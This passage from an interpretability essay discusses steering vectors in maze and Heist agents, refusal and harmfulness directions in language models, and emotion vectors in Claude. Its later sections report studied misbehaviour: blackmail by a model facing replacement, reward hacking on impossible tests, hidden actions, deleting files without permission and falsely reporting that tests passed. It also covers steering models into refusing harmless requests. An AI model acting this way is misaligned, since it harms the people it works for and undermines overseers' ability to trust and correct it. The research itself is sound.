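The vector might still mark that place as attractive rather than open. Or the network might detect the corridor first and raise the corner's priority in response, in which case each reading would be right about a different layer. Another reader of Turner's post suggested repeating the experiment at a later layer. A vector from that layer might capture the corner's attraction rather than the path that causes it, and subtracting the vector might then make the mouse less likely to go to the corner.

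### Smelling a donut and wanting one

The same question arises for Turner's imaginary donut vector, which comes from a difference in smell but is supposed to create a desire. In the maze, the corridor corresponds to the smell and the pull of the corner to the desire.

The answer depends on how far the smell's effects have spread when we record them. A recording of the whole brain would include any appetite the smell had already caused, so adding the difference might create the want directly. Turner recorded the maze network about halfway through, when the corridor had affected only nearby activations. Unless the network had already marked that area as a good place to go, the want would have to arise in later layers, as an ordinary response to what the mouse seemed to see.

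Turner acknowledges that the analogy might fail if the vector doesn't really make the network want the corner more, but finds it reasonable on the available evidence to say that it does. Turner uses "wants X" to mean something that "contextually influences the policy to steer towards X". This definition doesn't help distinguish the two readings, because a real corridor in the picture also influences the mouse to steer towards the corner.

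Another of Turner's hypothetical examples, a "nice vector", seems better suited to isolating a desire. It would be made from recordings of two situations that differ mainly in how much a person feels like being nice. To change how someone feels, an experimenter would usually have to change something they perceive, but could do so in many unrelated ways and average the results. The differences in perception would then tend to cancel out, leaving mostly what the situations had in common.

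## Switching targets in a key-collecting agent

The maze-solving mouse had only one kind of object to look for, so studying it revealed little about how a network chooses between several. A University of Cape Town master's thesis studied a network that collects up to three keys and a gem in a fixed order. The researcher found that adding the same number to every activation in a layer could make the agent go for a different key.

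### The task and the network

The game, Heist, comes from the same benchmark as the mouse's maze. The player moves through a maze to steal a gem behind up to three coloured locks, each of which needs a matching key. The keys always come in the same order: blue, green, red. As *EnvGen* (2024) notes, the game rewards only the gem, so the keys are useful only for opening locks. The benchmark's original paper, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), adds that the screen shows the keys the player holds and that the standard games need little or no memory. An agent can therefore tell from the current picture how far it has got.

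The network has five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the mouse's. After about 800 million steps of training on newly generated mazes, it earned an average reward of 9.99 out of 10.

For the steering tests, the researcher built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and put the three keys and the gem in different arms. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first in 93% of trials.

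Langosco and colleagues saw similar behavior in another game, where an agent uses keys to open chests. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. They describe it as having learned to collect as many keys as possible. The Heist agent might likewise pursue the blue key for its own sake, or it might act as if there were still a blue lock to open. Training would have rewarded both equally, so the agent's target is ambiguous even before anyone steers it.

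### One number added to every activation

The researcher steered the agent with an offset, a single number added to every activation in a layer. This is an activation vector whose entries are all equal. In the last convolutional layer, called conv4a, it had these effects:

| Offset | Key taken | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue | 93% |
| +4.8 | Green | 94% |
| −5.8 | Red | 52% |

The agent still navigated competently, though at extreme offsets it more often collected nothing. Steering vectors built like the cheese vector were much less effective at attracting the agent to a particular object or repelling it from one.

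A uniform offset can have such a specific effect because it raises some units in the next layer, lowers others and leaves the rest unchanged, depending on the sum of each unit's weights. Suppose a unit gives three activations weights of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2. Adding 1 to each activation raises the unit's total by 0.7. If the weights are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, they sum to zero and the total doesn't change.

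The vector contains nothing about the green key or any other object or place. Adding it sends the agent to the green key, but subtracting it sends the agent to the red one, and anyone who says the vector encodes the goal of getting the green key must explain both effects. We need to know what state the vector puts the network in.

### Why the agent might skip the blue key

The researcher first compared the network's activations when different objects lay at the end of the same corridor. The mouse's network had channels that tracked the cheese, but in this network the same channels responded to all four objects. As the agent moved, the channels' activations rose and fell in a similar pattern for every object (the average correlation was 0.93 in conv4a), but at a different level for each.

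Throughout an episode, strongly negative activations covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the activations around that object jumped to nearly zero. In one conv4a channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 by the end.

A positive offset might therefore make the start of the game resemble a later stage. Suppose that channel's average rises by the same amount, about 3.9, with each of the three keys. It would then be −8.7 once the agent had the blue key. Adding 4.8 at the start gives −7.8, which is closest to the average at that stage, when the next target is the green key.

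The agent acts as if it had already taken the blue key, so steering may have changed its model of the world rather than its goal. It may still be trying to collect the keys in order. The positive offset led it to the green key, which comes next, and this supports the world-model reading because a change of goal could as easily have sent it to the red key or the gem.

For a more direct check, a researcher could remove the blue key from the maze, draw it in the display of collected keys, and see whether the activations and choices match those under the offset. Fetsch and colleagues similarly compared an electric current with real motion. Drawing the key might have side effects, though, since Langosco and colleagues' agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys in its own display.

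### The red key

The stage-of-game explanation doesn't account for the red key. A negative offset should make the game look as if it had barely begun, so the agent should still go for the blue key first. The researcher suggests that the signal might wrap around, but is unsure. The red key always comes last in training, which could explain why it is hard to steer the agent there first, but not why a negative offset sends it there.

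If the steps are equal, as assumed above, an offset of about +8 should lead to the red key and one of about +12 to the gem. Results from an earlier layer, conv2a, hint at this order. The agent took the red key in 75% of trials at +0.30 and the gem in 12% at +0.40. But in conv4a, where the researcher illustrated the rise in activations, the offset that favoured the red key was negative, contrary to this prediction.

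A desire reading can fit all three results. Suppose each key attracts the agent with a certain strength, the agent goes to the strongest, and the offset changes the strengths as follows:

| Offset | Blue (10) | Green (6 + offset) | Red (5 − offset) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 5 | Blue |
| +4.8 | 10 | 10.8 | 0.2 | Green |
| −5.8 | 10 | 0.2 | 10.8 | Red |

The fit is weak evidence because these numbers could have taken any values. With different values, the positive offset could have led the agent to the red key and the negative one to the green. The stage-of-game explanation is easier to falsify, and it predicts one result correctly and one incorrectly.

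The command reading is also hard to rule out. The researcher varied where each object lay within its arm of the cross, but unless the objects also swapped arms between these trials, an offset that pushed the agent towards one arm would look like a preference for the key there. This could explain the results for both the red and green keys. Repeating the offsets with the objects in swapped arms would settle the question.

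### Clearing part of the map

The researcher did swap the arms in a different experiment, which tested the supposed map of places to visit. The researcher clamped the activations for three of the four arms, holding them at zero while the network ran. The walls and paths stayed the same, but the agent went to the remaining arm in 100% of tests. When the objects changed places, it still avoided the clamped regions, whichever object was there.

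The researcher dropped channels one at a time and found that 13 of the 32 were enough for this effect. Removing one more lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

These results are stronger evidence than the offsets about how the network normally works, because zero is within the normal range of activations. They also help clarify what the negative activations do. The researcher describes them both as marking places to visit and as suppressing later targets, but these descriptions predict opposite results. If the activations suppressed a target, setting them to zero should have attracted the agent to it. Instead the agent stayed away, as it should if they mark places it has yet to visit.

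But clamping may remove more than that mark, because it erases everything those channels record about a region, perhaps including the presence of a key. Networks like this also often set negative activations to zero before passing them on. If this one does so straight after the clamped layer, an activation of −12 already has the same effect as 0, and clamping must work by removing *positive* activations. A researcher could check this by clamping only the negative activations.

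In other edits, the researcher set a channel to a chosen value at one location, and different values attracted the agent to different objects. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers gave similar results and did not yield a separate feature for each object. Most of the successful values were well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, and the researcher treats these experiments as probing what the weights make possible, not how the agent normally chooses. The offsets also produce activations outside the normal distribution, and the researcher is not certain that they work through the pathway the agent ordinarily uses.

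Most of the results come from one checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at one point in training. The negative regions also appear at other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels change, so the set of 13 channels may not apply to them.

### What each layer records

The researcher also trained probes on each layer to predict which object the agent was pursuing and which direction it should move in. The layers whose names begin with "fc" come after the convolutional layers, and each of their units receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

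| Layer | Accuracy for object | Accuracy for direction |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 20% | 25% |
| conv2a | 97% | 43% |
| conv3a | 99% | 64% |
| conv4a | 98% | 52% |
| fc1 | 88% | 63% |
| fc2 | 77% | 67% |
| fc3 | 20% | 21% |

The researcher concludes that the network first identifies its goal and then computes how to reach it. The middle rows fit this conclusion. The first row is puzzling because some single channels in conv1a could detect the blue key, the red key or the gem with over 90% accuracy. A probe with access to the whole layer could have used those channels alone, so its 20% accuracy may mean only that the probe was poorly trained.

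High probe accuracy doesn't show that the network represents a goal either. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a similar experiment in Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. Probes could predict what the agent would gather or craft next, but probes trained on the raw observation did about as well, because the situation usually made the next step obvious. Steering with the probes' vectors did not change what the agent pursued, but copying in 1% or less of the weights from a version retrained for a different goal, such as hunting cows, did. In Heist, the fixed order and the display of collected keys also make the next target easy to work out, so the probes need to be compared with probes trained on the raw picture.

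An offset at conv1a, the first layer, sent the agent to the gem in up to 50% of trials, compared with 12% for conv2a and 3% for conv4a. Units in this layer each cover a small patch of the picture, so they can hardly represent which of several distant objects the agent is after. The offset must have changed the information that later layers received about the picture, or disrupted their use of it. Yet if we judged only by where the agent went, we would conclude that the conv1a offset was the best of the three at giving the agent the "goal" of reaching the gem.

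### An item ticked off or a desire satisfied

Defenders of the desire reading have a good reply to the stage-of-game explanation. In *The 'Guise of the Ought-to-Be'*, Lauria (2017) discusses the "death of desire" principle that a desire ends once the person represents its object as achieved. For example, it is strange to say "I want to see Niagara Falls" while knowingly looking at them. Some philosophers reject the principle, but if it holds even roughly, we would expect a desire for a key to fade when the agent collects it, as the signal does. The offset might then weaken the desire directly, without making the agent register the key as collected.

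The map might also serve both functions. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, proposes that some representations work both like Anscombe's shopping list and like the detective's record. A map of places still to visit fits this well, because it records how far the agent has got and guides where it goes next. If the network has no other record of either, there may be no definite answer to whether the offset changed a belief or a desire.

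If the agent does have separate records, a maze with locks could reveal the difference. The researcher could put the green key behind the blue lock and add the positive offset at the start. An agent that registers the blue key as already collected should go to the blue lock and try to get through without a key. An agent that wants the green key more, but still registers that it has no blue key, should fetch the blue key first, as the action-based account of desire predicts. An agent this small may not be able to plan this way, in which case it might head for the lock either way. But if it fetched the blue key first, that would be hard to explain as a mistake about which keys it had.

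## Two vectors that both make a language model refuse

In the key-collecting game, a push towards one arm of the maze could have been mistaken for a preference for the key there. Refusal in language models raises a similar problem. A vector that makes a model refuse might make it represent the request as harmful, change what it is trying to do, or simply make the words of an apology more likely. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found two vectors that each make models refuse harmless requests. They then devised a question that a model should answer one way if it represents the request as harmful and another way if it is only being pushed to refuse.

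### Two positions in the prompt

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a user sends an instruction to a chat model, the software adds a few fixed tokens to mark where the reply should begin. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last of these added tokens. By either point, the model has read the whole instruction.

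Models mostly refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so comparing ordinary requests can't show whether a difference in activations reflects harmfulness or refusal. The researchers therefore looked at harmful requests the models had accepted and harmless ones they had refused. At the end of the instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it. Just before the reply, they clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

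To get the harmfulness direction, the researchers took the average activations for harmful requests at the end of the instruction and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The refusal direction comes from the position just before the reply and points from accepted requests towards refused ones. (A direction is an activation vector whose length the researcher is free to choose.)

The grouping alone doesn't establish what either direction represents. The researchers point out that the activations before the reply might still record harmfulness, and that the model might have accepted some harmful requests because it misjudged them.

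The angle between the directions doesn't settle the matter either. In Llama2 they are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of around 0.1. But *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) showed that vectors at right angles need not act independently in steering.

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made vectors for particular kinds of harm, such as fraud, and removed the part of each that pointed along a general harmfulness vector. If general harmfulness is (1, 0) and the fraud vector is (3, 2), the remainder is (0, 2). Adding these remainders at one layer usually moved the activations at later layers towards general harmfulness, and did so more than adding random vectors perpendicular to it. The refusal direction could likewise be almost perpendicular to harmfulness at the layer where researchers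 add it and still make a request seem harmful to the model a few layers later.

### The reply inversion task

Adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama2 and Llama3 refuse harmless requests. To find out whether the model had come to see those requests as harmful, Zhao and colleagues used what they call a reply inversion task:

1. Put the request inside a statement, such as that the user wants to make a cake.
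2. Ask whether the request could cause harm. Tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
3. Record the answer without steering. It should be "No" for a cake and "Certainly" for a bomb.
4. Add or subtract one of the directions and see whether the answer changes.

In an ordinary conversation, a model tends to refuse both when it detects harm and when it is steered towards refusal. Here, detecting harm should lead it to answer "Certainly", while steering it towards negative replies makes "No" more likely.

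Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it changed the answer about the bomb from "Certainly" to "No". Adding the refusal direction generally left the model's answers about harmless requests at "No".

That last result would be weak evidence on its own, because the unsteered model also answers "No" and the refusal direction may have had no effect on this kind of prompt. The bomb example is more informative. Adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which is the opposite of the change we would expect if the model represented the request as more harmful.

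The bomb example also helps with a desire reading that the cake example can't exclude. As with hunger and the belief about food, a stronger aversion to harm and a higher estimate of its probability could each make the model refuse. But a model that had only become more averse to harm would still take the cake to be harmless and should answer "No". A stronger aversion to harm therefore predicts the same behaviour with the cake as a push towards words of refusal does:

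| What the vector does | Asked for a cake recipe | Could the cake request cause harm? | Could the bomb request cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Helps | No | Certainly |
| Makes requests seem more harmful | Refuses | Certainly | Certainly |
| Makes the model more averse to harm | Refuses | No | Certainly |
| Favours words of refusal | Refuses | No | No |

Steering with the refusal direction produced the pattern expected of a vector that promotes words of refusal. If it had made the model more averse to harm, we would not expect the model to start calling a bomb harmless.

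The harmfulness direction fits the world-model reading. A simple command reading doesn't explain its effect, because a push towards one fixed kind of reply wouldn't make a model decline to give a cake recipe and then answer "Certainly" to a question about it. Greater aversion to harm doesn't explain the effect either, because it wouldn't change the answer to that question.

### Results in newer models

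Later studies support the separation between judging and refusing, with some exceptions. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used the same kind of task and steered with a harm direction, which reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama result did not hold up in a comparison with random directions of the same size, where the harm direction reversed no replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The study's causal evidence therefore comes only from Qwen.

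Park and colleagues ran the task on three models with their vectors for 11 kinds of harm, again after removing general harmfulness. They also tested whether each vector made the model refuse harmless requests. Two of the vectors had very different effects in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Vector | Increase in answers of "Certainly" | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 60.6 percentage points | 1.0% |
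| Illegal activity | 5.1 percentage points | 7.1% |

So a vector can make a model call many more requests harmful while hardly ever making it refuse them. These are extreme cases, though. Within each model, the vectors that most affected judgments also tended to cause the most refusals, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.94. The researchers added the vectors only to the embedded request's tokens when asking about harm, but to the whole instruction and the fixed tokens after it when testing for refusal. That should have given the hate vector more opportunity to cause refusals, which makes the 1.0% more surprising.

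We would expect this gap if the vector supplies a belief. On the action-based account, believing that a request is harmful leads to refusal only in a system that is also disposed to avoid harm. But the model's answer about harm and its decision to refuse might also depend on different internal records.

### What the harmfulness direction registers

If the signal at the end of the instruction is a judgment about the request, it should not depend much on whether a particular model will refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this in 15 models using cases where the models disagreed.

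The experiment compared two models at a time, using only the requests that one refused and the other answered. For each model, it measured how often the model's internal harm score ranked a request it had refused above one it had answered. If both scores depend on the request in the same way, each success for one model is a failure for the other, so the two rates sum to 1 (for example, 0.7 and 0.3). If each score follows its own model's decision, both rates can be 0.7, which sums to 1.4.

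The signal at the end of the instruction was largely shared between models, while the signal just before the reply followed each model's own decision. These results didn't involve steering, so off-distribution activations can't explain them. They agree with what Zhao and colleagues found from the models' mistakes.

Even "harmfulness" may overstate what the signal represents. Zhao and colleagues built a detector of harmful requests from the signal at the end of the instruction. Mishra and colleagues compared it with a simple classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a request. On reworded requests, the simple classifier ranked harm better in all 15 models. The signal might therefore register that a request sounds dangerous but carry little information about what would happen if someone carried it out. It would then be a cruder representation of the request, but it would still represent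 the request rather than a goal.

### What remains for the refusal direction

The refusal direction need not change what the model wants, even if it doesn't change what the model takes to be harmful. The command reading also fits the answers about both the cake and the bomb. Zhao and colleagues favour this reading, saying that the direction "directly triggers" tokens with the meaning of refusal.

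The task also rules out only part of the world-model reading, because it asks about harm and a model can decline for other reasons. For instance, it might register that it lacks the information or that the rules forbid an answer. Researchers could invert these questions too by telling the model to answer "Certainly" if it is unable to help and "No" if it is able. If the refusal direction makes the model register that it can't help, the answer should change to "Certainly".

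Some evidence also suggests that refusal can depend on a narrower representation of harm than a model's stated judgments do. Reblitz-Richardson resampled activations between matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3, replacing only a part that carries moral content. This reproduced 66% of the effect that swapping the full activations had on moral judgment, but only 24% of the effect on refusal. In Llama-3.1, the figures were 79% for judgment and 85% for refusal at the layer tested. So in some models, the refusal direction might strengthen a harm signal that drives refusal without affecting what the model says about harm. This could explain why the answer about the cake stayed at "No", but not why the answer about the bomb changed.

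### Declining to answer and saying "No"

Everything so far treats "No" as a refusal, which is questionable. In the comments on the blog version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader called jamies pointed out that a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than declined to answer it. The reader suggested the result might therefore undermine the idea that the refusal direction controls refusal at all.

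Zhao largely accepted the point, replying that the name "refusal direction" is "mainly a functional description". Zhao added that the direction may work in a shallower way than true refusal, by directly eliciting words that models learned in training to use when they refuse. Zhao left open whether language models have any concept of declining to answer beyond producing such words.

The reader then asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No". Zhao said that the model may ignore the question and decline to answer, or may still say something like "No". These outputs are slightly more varied than a push towards a single word would produce, but a push towards negative replies in general would account for both.

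The family may be quite broad. In *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a refusal direction computed in one language also works in others, even though refusals begin with different words. In Qwen2.5-7B, they typically begin with "I" in English and with part of an apology in Japanese. A direction that only raised the probability of the English word "Sorry" would be unlikely to transfer like this. The direction they found could still be a more abstract command to produce a refusal in whatever language the conversation is in.

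Mishra and colleagues found another sign that the activations just before the reply reflect more than stock phrases. On the reworded requests, a score based on these activations flagged 44% of the harmful ones, while searching the replies for phrases such as an apology caught 32% with the same rate of false alarms. Much of the difference came from replies that hedged, left out the harmful part or refused in other words. The activations may reflect a plan to withhold help, whatever form it takes, or the model may have come close to apologising in those cases, which would also raise the score. Because the researchers read these activations but did not steer with them, the result can't distinguish between these explanations.

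### What an aim of not helping would look like

The existing answers are hard to explain if the refusal direction gave the model a goal of not helping. A model with the goal of being unhelpful in general should have avoided answering "No" about the cake, because that answer is correct. A model with only the goal of not helping with the request itself could answer truthfully about the cake, but would have no reason to lie about the bomb.

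A better test would require the model to help if it refused in words. For instance, researchers could tell the model that it must write the cake recipe unless its first word is "Certainly". If the vector promotes words of refusal, the model should start with "No" or "Sorry" and then have to write the recipe. If the vector encodes a goal of not helping, the model should start with "Certainly", provided that it understands the rule.

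Researchers could also give the model a task with no conversation in it, such as sorting files with a few software tools. This would apply the general test for a desire, which is whether a system reaches the same outcome by different means. If the vector gave the model the goal of not helping, the model might leave the files alone, sort them uselessly or hand the job back, depending on what the tools allowed. If the vector only made it produce words of refusal, it might well apologise and then sort the files anyway.

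Researchers would need to ask the model, in the same runs, whether the request is harmful. A model that classified a cake recipe as dangerous would also find different ways to avoid writing it, even if its goals had not changed.

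## Emotion vectors that shift a language model's choices

A vector that makes a model refuse may only make words of refusal more likely. Some vectors named after emotions are harder to explain this way, because they change which of two activities a model prefers and how often it cheats at programming. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, found such vectors in the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described them in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They say the model has "functional emotions", meaning that representations of emotion concepts lead it to behave somewhat as a person with the emotion would, but they don't claim that it feels anything.

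### Making vectors from stories

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, all with a character who feels that emotion. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged each story's activations from the 50th token on, since the emotion should be apparent by then. An emotion's vector is the average over its 1,200 stories minus the average across all the emotions. The researchers also removed the part of each vector that lay along the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

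The vectors respond to a text's meaning as well as its wording. When a user says they have taken Tylenol, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the stated dose rises to dangerous levels. The vectors also respond to other people's emotions. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, gives an example in which Claude plays an email assistant. The "desperate" vector is active while Claude reads an executive's desperate emails, and again while it reasons about its own predicament.

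So the vector seems to represent desperation regardless of who is desperate. In Chalmers's terms, this is evidence about its content but not about the attitude, since a person can recognise desperation in a letter without being desperate. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) make a similar objection in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, suggesting that the vectors are learned representations of emotion *concepts*. In people, fear also narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes what the person is motivated to do, and they would want to see lasting changes of this kind before crediting a model with emotions.

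That is a reasonable standard, but their claim that Claude's emotion representations do not narrow its attention or shift its motivation is less secure. What a language model attends to depends on its activations, so a vector could change it, and only measurement would show whether it does.

### Steering one option at a time

To test whether the vectors affect preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, ranging from helpful to unsafe. They asked Claude which of two it would prefer, for every pair in both orders, and compared the scores it gave to the answers "A" and "B". From these choices they calculated an Elo rating for each activity, as chess federations do for players. In the usual version, the probability of choosing A over B is

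P(A over B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)/400))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583.

When the researchers asked Claude how it would feel about doing each activity, they also measured how strongly each vector activated on the words describing that activity. The "blissful" vector's activation correlated with the ratings at 0.71, and the "hostile" vector's at −0.74.

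They then divided the activities into two halves and repeated the choices, adding a vector at the tokens that described activities in one half and leaving the other half unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual scale, an activity that was chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time after a gain of 212 points and 15% of the time after a loss of 303. Across the 35 vectors they tried, a vector's steering effect correlated at 0.85 with its original correlation with preference.

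Steering one option in a choice is more informative than steering a whole run. Suppose the model chooses A with probability σ(*a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* measure how attractive the two options are. Adding 1 to both leaves the choice unchanged, but adding 1 only to *a* turns an even choice into a 73% preference for A. General changes, such as a more cheerful tone, therefore tend to cancel out. A push towards answering "A" also tends to cancel out, because each activity appears equally often in each position. Extra attention to the steered words can't explain the effect alone, since the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors had opposite effects.

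This rules out the simplest command readings, but not the world-model reading. Adding the "hostile" vector to the words "writing a letter" might make the model represent the activity as writing a hostile letter. A model with unchanged preferences would then avoid it, just as the mouse would go to an empty square if the network registered cheese there. Having the model describe the steered activity would test this.

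Some evidence suggests that emotion vectors pick up facts about an activity. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, describes asking the model for its preferences in several ways. When the model was asked which task it would most enjoy, the vectors most correlated with its choices were "awestruck", "triumphant" and "infatuated". When it was asked where it could be most helpful, the top vector was "desperate", with a correlation of 0.48. That vector probably reflected the *user's* desperation, and therefore their need for help, rather than a liking for desperation in the model.

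### Other models, other results

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) derived a vector from a model's choices rather than from emotion words. They had Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to complete, estimated a utility for each task from its choices, and trained a probe to predict those utilities from the model's activations. They used the probe's weights as a "preference vector". When they added this vector to the activations at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other, the probability that the model chose the task with the added vector rose to about 99%. Reversing the signs lowered that probability to about 1%. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

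When they steered only one of two harmless tasks, subtracting the vector could reliably stop the model from choosing that task, but adding it made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. They suspect this is because the model already valued most such tasks highly. The cheese vector had a similar asymmetry, but a ceiling on the mouse's choices did not explain that one. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe predicted preferences even better than in Gemma, but steering with the probe's vector had no comparable effect.

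*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) found that emotion vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, again correlated with the model's preferences, at 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile", but that steering with these two vectors moved ratings in the opposite direction. Adding "content" lowered the steered activities' ratings by 4.6 points on average, and adding "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Across 35 vectors, the correlation between a vector's correlation with preference and its steering effect was −0.96.

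Hong's explanation is that the steered half included unpleasant and harmful activities, which positive vectors made Llama like much less, while making it like helpful ones slightly more. If so, the vectors did not simply make every steered activity more appealing. The changes were also tiny, and Hong steered at one layer while Sofroniew and colleagues steered at several, so the reversal may not mean much. But the results from Llama and Qwen both show that a vector can track preference closely without controlling it in the expected way.

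### Desperation and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude throughout longer tasks. In one, Claude plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. According to Goldenberg and Gross, steering the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and steering it in the opposite direction reduced the rate to 0%.

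In another task, Claude had to write code to pass a set of tests that no honest solution could fully pass. It could still cheat by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. In an unsteered run, the "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked as the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed.

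Subtracting the "calm" vector made the model cheat, with outbursts in capital letters. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. This counts against the simple explanation that the vector makes the model write desperate words and those words lead it to cheat.

It is less clear what the vector does change. Desperate people usually want something badly and believe they are running out of ways to get it. Stories about desperate characters would contain both the desire and the belief, so a vector made from them could carry either or both.

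### Emotions or situations

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues for a version of the world-model reading, in which emotion vectors encode the model's beliefs about its situation. On this hypothesis, the model represents features of its situation, such as how few options it has left or whether anyone is monitoring it, and then does what usually follows in such situations. Emotion vectors would shift its choices because people describe situations in emotional language.

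Peiris's best argument is that any vector made from stories about an emotion will also capture the situations in which people have that emotion, and this method cannot separate the two. This seems right, and it applies to every experiment with the story-based vectors.

The arguments from particular results are weaker. Anthropic found that adding vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" to an earlier version of Mythos Preview made it take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Vectors for frustration and paranoia, and for personality traits such as "perfectionist", made it take fewer. Peiris thinks that emotions and traits are too different to share an effect unless both put the model in a careful, risk-aware context, but different causes often have the same effect. Anthropic also found that the vectors that reduced destructive actions made the model stop and think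 more often, which could explain the shared effect under either hypothesis.

Peiris also points to a run in which Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. Activation of its "desperate" vector fell when it settled for a trivial version of the problem, and activation of its "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this anomalous if the vectors are functional emotions, since the model had achieved nothing. However, people are often satisfied with incorrect proofs when they haven't noticed the mistake.

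Peiris treats the model's composed tone while cheating as a third piece of evidence, because Peiris expects real desperation to be visible. But people can hide desperation. Peiris later cites the same result as a case where steering changed the tone but not the behaviour, when in fact it changed the behaviour and left the tone composed.

Peiris makes a fair complaint that the functional-emotions hypothesis becomes hard to falsify if each kind of misbehaviour can have its own emotion. The situational hypothesis is just as flexible, since one can also name a situation for each kind of misbehaviour. Both need to predict something in advance, and Peiris proposes two main tests:

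- Measure the emotion vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview hid what it had done. Researchers have already found features for concealment and avoiding suspicion in these episodes with a sparse autoencoder. If the emotion vectors stay flat while those features are active, the emotion vectors are missing something important.
- Look for features linked to cheating in the runs where the model repeatedly failed. If they become active before the "desperate" vector rises, or at the same time, desperation is probably a by-product of the situation.

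The concealment test would show whether emotion vectors are enough for monitoring a model, a large part of Peiris's concern, but not whether desperation causes cheating in other episodes. The timing test is closer to that question but still indirect, because a cause can act alongside others that started earlier. Neither test changes any activations, and Peiris accepts that finding the right description of what drives the model would require interventions.

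### A vector for things going badly

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) have since made such an intervention in *Breaking Bad*. They had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, without using emotional words or stating how the task was going. They took the difference in average activations between the two kinds of story as a "task badness" vector. Its activity rose with the number of failed attempts a model had just read about, but not with the number of seconds a test had taken, which appeared in the same passage.

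The researchers then gave the model Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests, on which it cheated 97% of the time. Subtracting a moderate amount of the task badness vector reduced this to 39%. Subtracting a "desperation" vector reduced it less, as Peiris might have predicted. But subtracting a vector for the task being impossible also reduced it less, although that concept sounds closest to having no options left. When the researchers split the task badness vector into parts, the part related to mood had the strongest effect.

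What the model wrote about the tests gives a second measurement, like the question about harm in the reply inversion task. Suppose the model cheats when

*w*(*c* − *h*) > *k*

Here *w* is how much it wants the tests to pass, *c* and *h* are the chances that cheating and honest work will succeed, and *k* is its reluctance to cheat. Subtracting the vector could reduce cheating by changing any of these, but we would expect different side effects:

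| What subtracting the vector does | Model calls the tests impossible | Model keeps trying honest fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Raises *h*, the chance of honest success | No | Yes |
| Lowers *w*, the desire to pass | Yes | No |
| Raises *k*, the reluctance to cheat | Yes | Possibly |
| Observed at a moderate dose | Yes | Yes |

The steered model still recognised that the tests contradicted each other, but in the runs where it didn't cheat, it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the limit. Greater reluctance to cheat fits this behaviour better than a new belief that honest work could succeed or a weaker desire to pass. So does patience, which is neither a belief nor a desire but affects how long an agent sticks to a plan. The new belief is hard to reconcile with the model's recognition of the contradiction, unless its expectations about its next attempt are separate from what it writes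 about the tests. A model with a weaker desire to pass should have stopped and reported the problem.

Doubling the steering strength stopped the cheating altogether, but for a different reason. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even just after reading that it had failed. At this strength, the world-model interpretation is plainly right. The vector therefore seems to work differently at different strengths. Someone who counted only how often the model cheated would miss this, because the rate fell smoothly from 97% to zero.

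### When calm makes a model cheat

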